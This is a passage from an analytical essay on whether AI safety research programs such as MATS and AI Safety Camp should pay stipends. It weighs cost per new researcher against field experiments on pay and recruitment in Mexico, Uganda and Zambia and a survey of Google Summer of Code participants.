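The $53,000 could be too low, because Arb generously assumes that each of those grants produces a researcher who wouldn't otherwise have entered the field. If only half do, each new researcher costs $106,000 and the stipends need to add fewer than two people. Counting only new researchers also leaves out people who would have entered the field anyway but do so sooner. Ryan Kidd of MATS, commenting on Arb's report, said that such acceleration accounts for much of his program's impact.

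However, $53,000 per researcher is too high for a donor who could fund a second camp instead. Without stipends, the fuller version costs $128,000, or about $15,500 per new researcher at Arb's low rate. If unpaid participants did as well as Arb's sample, $185,000 would produce 12 new researchers rather than 3.5. MATS made a similar choice when it cut its stipend to admit more scholars. The camp probably has enough applicants for a second camp, but organizers are harder to find. Linsefors stepped down before the eleventh edition because she was tired of organizing.

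The case for the targeted stipends is much stronger. At $53,000 per researcher, a $1,000 stipend is worth paying if it raises the recipient's chance of becoming a researcher by 1.9 percentage points. The 42 stipends in the tenth edition cost $42,000, so they needed to produce 0.8 of an additional researcher to be worthwhile. At Arb's rates, two to four of those 42 people would go into AI safety because of the camp, and the stipends would be worth their cost if one of them could not have done it without the money.

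## What field experiments in other occupations show about pay

Surveys and program histories cannot separate the effect of pay from other factors. MATS housed and fed its fellows as well as paying them, and when AI Safety Camp cut its stipends, interest in AI safety was growing anyway. Economists have isolated the effect of pay in other occupations by randomly varying pay or how recruiters advertise it. Three of their experiments, all on recruitment for public services in poor areas, test whether better terms attract more capable people or people who care less about the work.

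### Who applies when the terms improve

In 2011 Mexico's federal government was hiring 350 development agents to work in some of its poorest municipalities. It offered 5,000 pesos a month (about $500) in 65 randomly chosen towns and 3,750 pesos in 41 others. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, compared the 2,254 people who took the screening exam. Applicants in the high-wage towns had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their previous jobs. They scored about a fifth of a standard deviation higher on an IQ test, and they also scored higher on a questionnaire about motivation for public service. The high-wage towns averaged 26% more applicants, though that difference could be due to chance.

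Job offers at the higher wage were also 35% more likely to lead to a hire, partly because officials found it easier to reach those candidates again. Some people who had refused 3,750 pesos accepted when officials later offered 5,000.

The two wages in the Mexican experiment differ by a third, as do the $30 and $40 an hour that MATS has paid. Survey answers from MATS alumni imply that the higher rate would raise acceptances by about 18%. The effect in Mexico was almost twice as large, so the survey may have understated how many people a lower stipend turns away. The comparison is loose, because the Mexican jobs were full-time and in places where many candidates did not want to work. Both Mexican wages were also above what most local workers earned, so the experiment can't show what happens when a program pays nothing.

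In Uganda, higher advertised pay did put off some public-spirited people. BRAC, a large nonprofit, was recruiting women in 315 villages to give their neighbors health advice and check on pregnant women and new mothers. The women, called health promoters, received no wage but earned a margin on the soap, salt and medicines they sold. Their earnings varied so much that BRAC could truthfully advertise very different figures. Depending on the village, the leaflet gave monthly earnings as at least 7,000 shillings (about $2), an average of 30,000, or up to 200,000 (about $59).

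*Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019) found that the higher figures attracted more applicants but discouraged the most public-spirited women. According to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, about three women applied for each vacancy under the highest figure, compared with two under the lowest. Deserranno's thesis, *Essays in Development Economics* (2015), which contains an earlier version of the study, found that women who had volunteered in health care were 36% less likely to apply under the highest figure than under the lowest, while those who had not were three times as likely. It also found that the women BRAC recruited under the highest figure gave 55% less when asked to donate privately to a health charity.

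The third experiment varied career prospects instead of pay. In 2010 Zambia's government was creating a new job for rural health workers. In half of its 48 participating districts, the recruitment poster asked, "Want to serve your community?" In the other half, it promised a chance to "boost your career" and listed more senior jobs that recruits might move into. Neither poster mentioned a wage. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, measured the school exam results and public spirit of 1,585 applicants, and then of the people whom local panels chose from among them:

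| Average score | Career poster | Community poster |
|---|---|---|
| Exam results, all applicants | 24.8 | 23.3 |
| Exam results, those chosen | 27.2 | 25.6 |
| Public spirit, all applicants | 2.34 | 2.51 |
| Public spirit, those chosen | 2.55 | 2.55 |

The career poster attracted applicants with better exam results. They also seemed less public-spirited on average, though that difference was not statistically significant and disappeared among the people the panels chose.

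### Why only Uganda lost public-spirited recruits

The size of the pay increase probably isn't the reason. The highest figure on BRAC's leaflets was almost 30 times the lowest, but the women who saw it expected to earn only about 30% more per hour, which is close to the difference between the two Mexican wages.

Deserranno suggests that the women used the pay to judge what kind of job it was. BRAC and the position were both new to their villages, and the job combined health visits with selling. In a separate experiment with 6,844 women, those who saw the highest pay figure were 17% more likely than those who saw the lowest to think that promoters did the job for money rather than to improve health. They also expected promoters to spend more of their time selling. In Mexico and Zambia the employer was the government and the job involved no selling, so applicants could infer less about its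 purpose from better terms.

By this reasoning, an established program like MATS should be able to raise its stipend without putting off many applicants, because they can easily find out what its fellows do. A new program run by an AI company is more like BRAC. Applicants might reasonably wonder whether a very high stipend means that they will mostly be helping the company build its products. A stipend can also make a good impression, as it did on the MATS alumnus who took it as a sign of a serious program. Deserranno's middle figure, the 30,000-shilling average, did not significantly deter public-spirited women, so a modest stipend seems unlikely to deter public-spirited applicants.

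Competition for places may matter as well. In Zambia there were 7.4 applicants for each position, and the selection panels put a lot of weight on exam results. Ashraf and colleagues argue that picking the ablest applicants also tends to bring in committed ones, even if better terms have attracted many people who care less. Someone with excellent results usually has better-paid options, so if she applies for a rural health job anyway, she probably cares about the work. BRAC had less scope to select this way because it had only two or three applicants in each village.

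Research fellowships that accept fewer than 5% of applicants can be far choosier than the Zambian panels, so the average applicant's motives hardly matter to them. But this argument depends on the job paying less than able people could earn elsewhere. It works for a software engineer who gives up a large salary for $5,000 a month, but much less well for one who is offered $3,850 a week. It is also weaker for a beginners' course, which cannot select for research ability. MLSS had more than four applicants per place and still graduated five students whose main motive was money.

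The Ugandan study also has stronger evidence on motivation than the Mexican one. Deserranno asked women about their volunteering before they knew there was a job, and later measured how much money they gave away. The Mexican applicants answered questions about public service in an exam for a public service job. Dal Bó and colleagues found no sign that applicants had distorted their answers, but people competing for a higher wage have more reason to give the answers an employer wants.

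### How the recruits performed

Attracting better applicants is only useful if they do better work. The Mexican study did not measure job performance, and the other two studies had conflicting results.

In Zambia, health workers recruited with the career poster made 29% more household visits over 18 months and held twice as many community meetings. In the areas they served, the share of young children who were underweight was 25% lower. All recruits trained together for a year and learned about the same career prospects, so the differences should come from who was recruited rather than from what they were promised. The two groups were about equally likely to stay in the job.

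The traits that Ashraf and colleagues measured, such as exam results, explained only 44% of the difference in visits. The better terms had attracted people who were more effective in ways those traits did not capture. If the same is true of AI safety, screening the remaining applicants more carefully could not fully make up for the people a program loses by paying nothing.

In Uganda, women recruited with the highest earnings figure were 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years than those recruited with the lowest. J-PAL adds that the lowest-figure group carried out more checks on mothers and received better performance scores. BRAC now emphasizes the voluntary side of the job more when it recruits.

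Some of the women may have quit out of disappointment, since every promoter earned money in the same way, whatever the leaflet had led her to expect. When Deserranno accounted for how public-spirited the recruits were, the effect on quitting shrank by 40%, so self-selection explains part of it but perhaps not all. Even the middle figure increased quitting by 8 points, though it had not significantly deterred public-spirited women. A program that pays the stipend it advertises does not cause this kind of disappointment.

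Neither result transfers easily to a ten-week fellowship. The jobs were lasting ones, and most of the Zambian applicants were farmers with few other chances at skilled work. AI safety participants are more likely to be students or engineers who can go back to a degree or a well-paid job. The closest equivalent to quitting is leaving AI safety once the stipend ends, and a program's funders care more about that than about whether people finish the ten weeks.

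### Whether a small payment is worse than none

The experiment in Mexico compared applicants who had not yet started, and the other two compared recruits who then worked on the same kind of terms. So none of the three tests whether payment weakens people's motivation once they arrive.

Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's "Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All" (2000), the best-known experimental work on this, found that people offered a very small reward for each correct answer on a test did worse than people offered no such reward. If stipends work the same way, AI Safety Camp's $1,000 for three months might be just enough to make volunteers feel badly paid, at least in rich countries.

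Unlike a reward for each correct answer, a stipend does not increase when a participant solves one more problem, so there is no tiny reward to make the extra effort seem pointless. Requiring completion makes a stipend somewhat more like Gneezy and Rustichini's payments, because students can then ask what is the least they must do to get the money.

Later experiments with service workers suggest that the form of a reward matters. *Pro-Social Motivation and the Design of Incentives* (Ashraf and Bandiera, 2016) compared high financial rewards, low financial rewards, unpaid volunteering and a display of stars that grew with the social value of what people sold. Those with stars sold twice as many packs. *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, by Voors, Humphreys and colleagues, found that financial incentives made a difference in Sierra Leone and displaced little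 of people's other motivation ("limited crowding out"). Changing how workers were recruited achieved little there, unlike in Zambia. Both experiments rewarded work that is easy to count, unlike a newcomer's research.

### What Google's summer students said

The closest parallel to an AI safety program comes from a survey rather than an experiment. Google Summer of Code pays students to spend three months writing open-source software (software that anyone can use and change) under a mentor. When Silva, Wiese and colleagues (2019) described the program in *Google Summer of Code*, the stipend was $3,000 to $6,600, depending on the country, and students had to pass every stage to receive all of it. The researchers surveyed participants from 2010 to 2015 and asked whether they would have joined if the program had lacked one of its attractions.

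About 30% of the students considered the stipend essential, while 44% would not have joined unless they could put the program on their CV, and 67% needed the technical challenge. The share who needed the stipend is much smaller than at MATS or MLSS. But not all of the other 70% would have joined without pay, because more students gave a neutral answer about the stipend than about any other attraction. They were also imagining an unpaid program with Google's name on it, which a little-known AI safety course can't offer.

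By contrast, 91% of mentors thought the stipend was essential to students. Silva and colleagues suspect that students were reluctant to admit to financial motives. One student called joining merely for the money "something of utter shame", and students who expect that reaction have a reason to play down the stipend. But mentors can't observe students' motives directly, and may have been thinking of their worst students. One mentor said that many of his students seemed to want to do the bare minimum to get paid. Only 141 of the 1,000 students and 53 of the 730 mentors replied, so neither percentage is precise.

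The need for a stipend rose with experience. Among students who had been developing software for two to five years, 61 would have joined without one and 20 would not. Among those with at least ten years' experience, only 5 would have joined and 15 would not. The numbers are small, but the pattern would fit experienced people giving up more income to take part. Beginners also gain more from having a program on their CV. An unpaid AI safety program might therefore fill its places with capable undergraduates and still lose most experienced engineers.

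Those who wrote about how they used the money were also divided. Thirteen mentioned tuition and ten mentioned living expenses, while another ten saw it as payment for their time. Only the first two uses clearly support the argument that stipends widen access. Silva and colleagues found no significant difference in motivation between students from richer and poorer countries, which slightly weakens the case for using country of residence as a proxy for need. But with 141 students from 34 countries, they could easily have missed a difference.

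The stipend did not keep many students involved after the summer. Before the program, 57% intended to keep contributing to their project, but in an earlier study the same researchers found that only about 16% were still doing so a few months later.

Silva and colleagues propose that summer programs also offer unpaid places, because so many students join for reasons other than pay. Anyone who takes an unpaid place shows that their minimum acceptable stipend is zero, which a survey can't establish. But unpaid participants still need mentors. One Google mentor estimated that the work had taken him 200 hours, and Debian, a large open-source project, did not take part in the 2017 program because some of its regular mentors were worn out.
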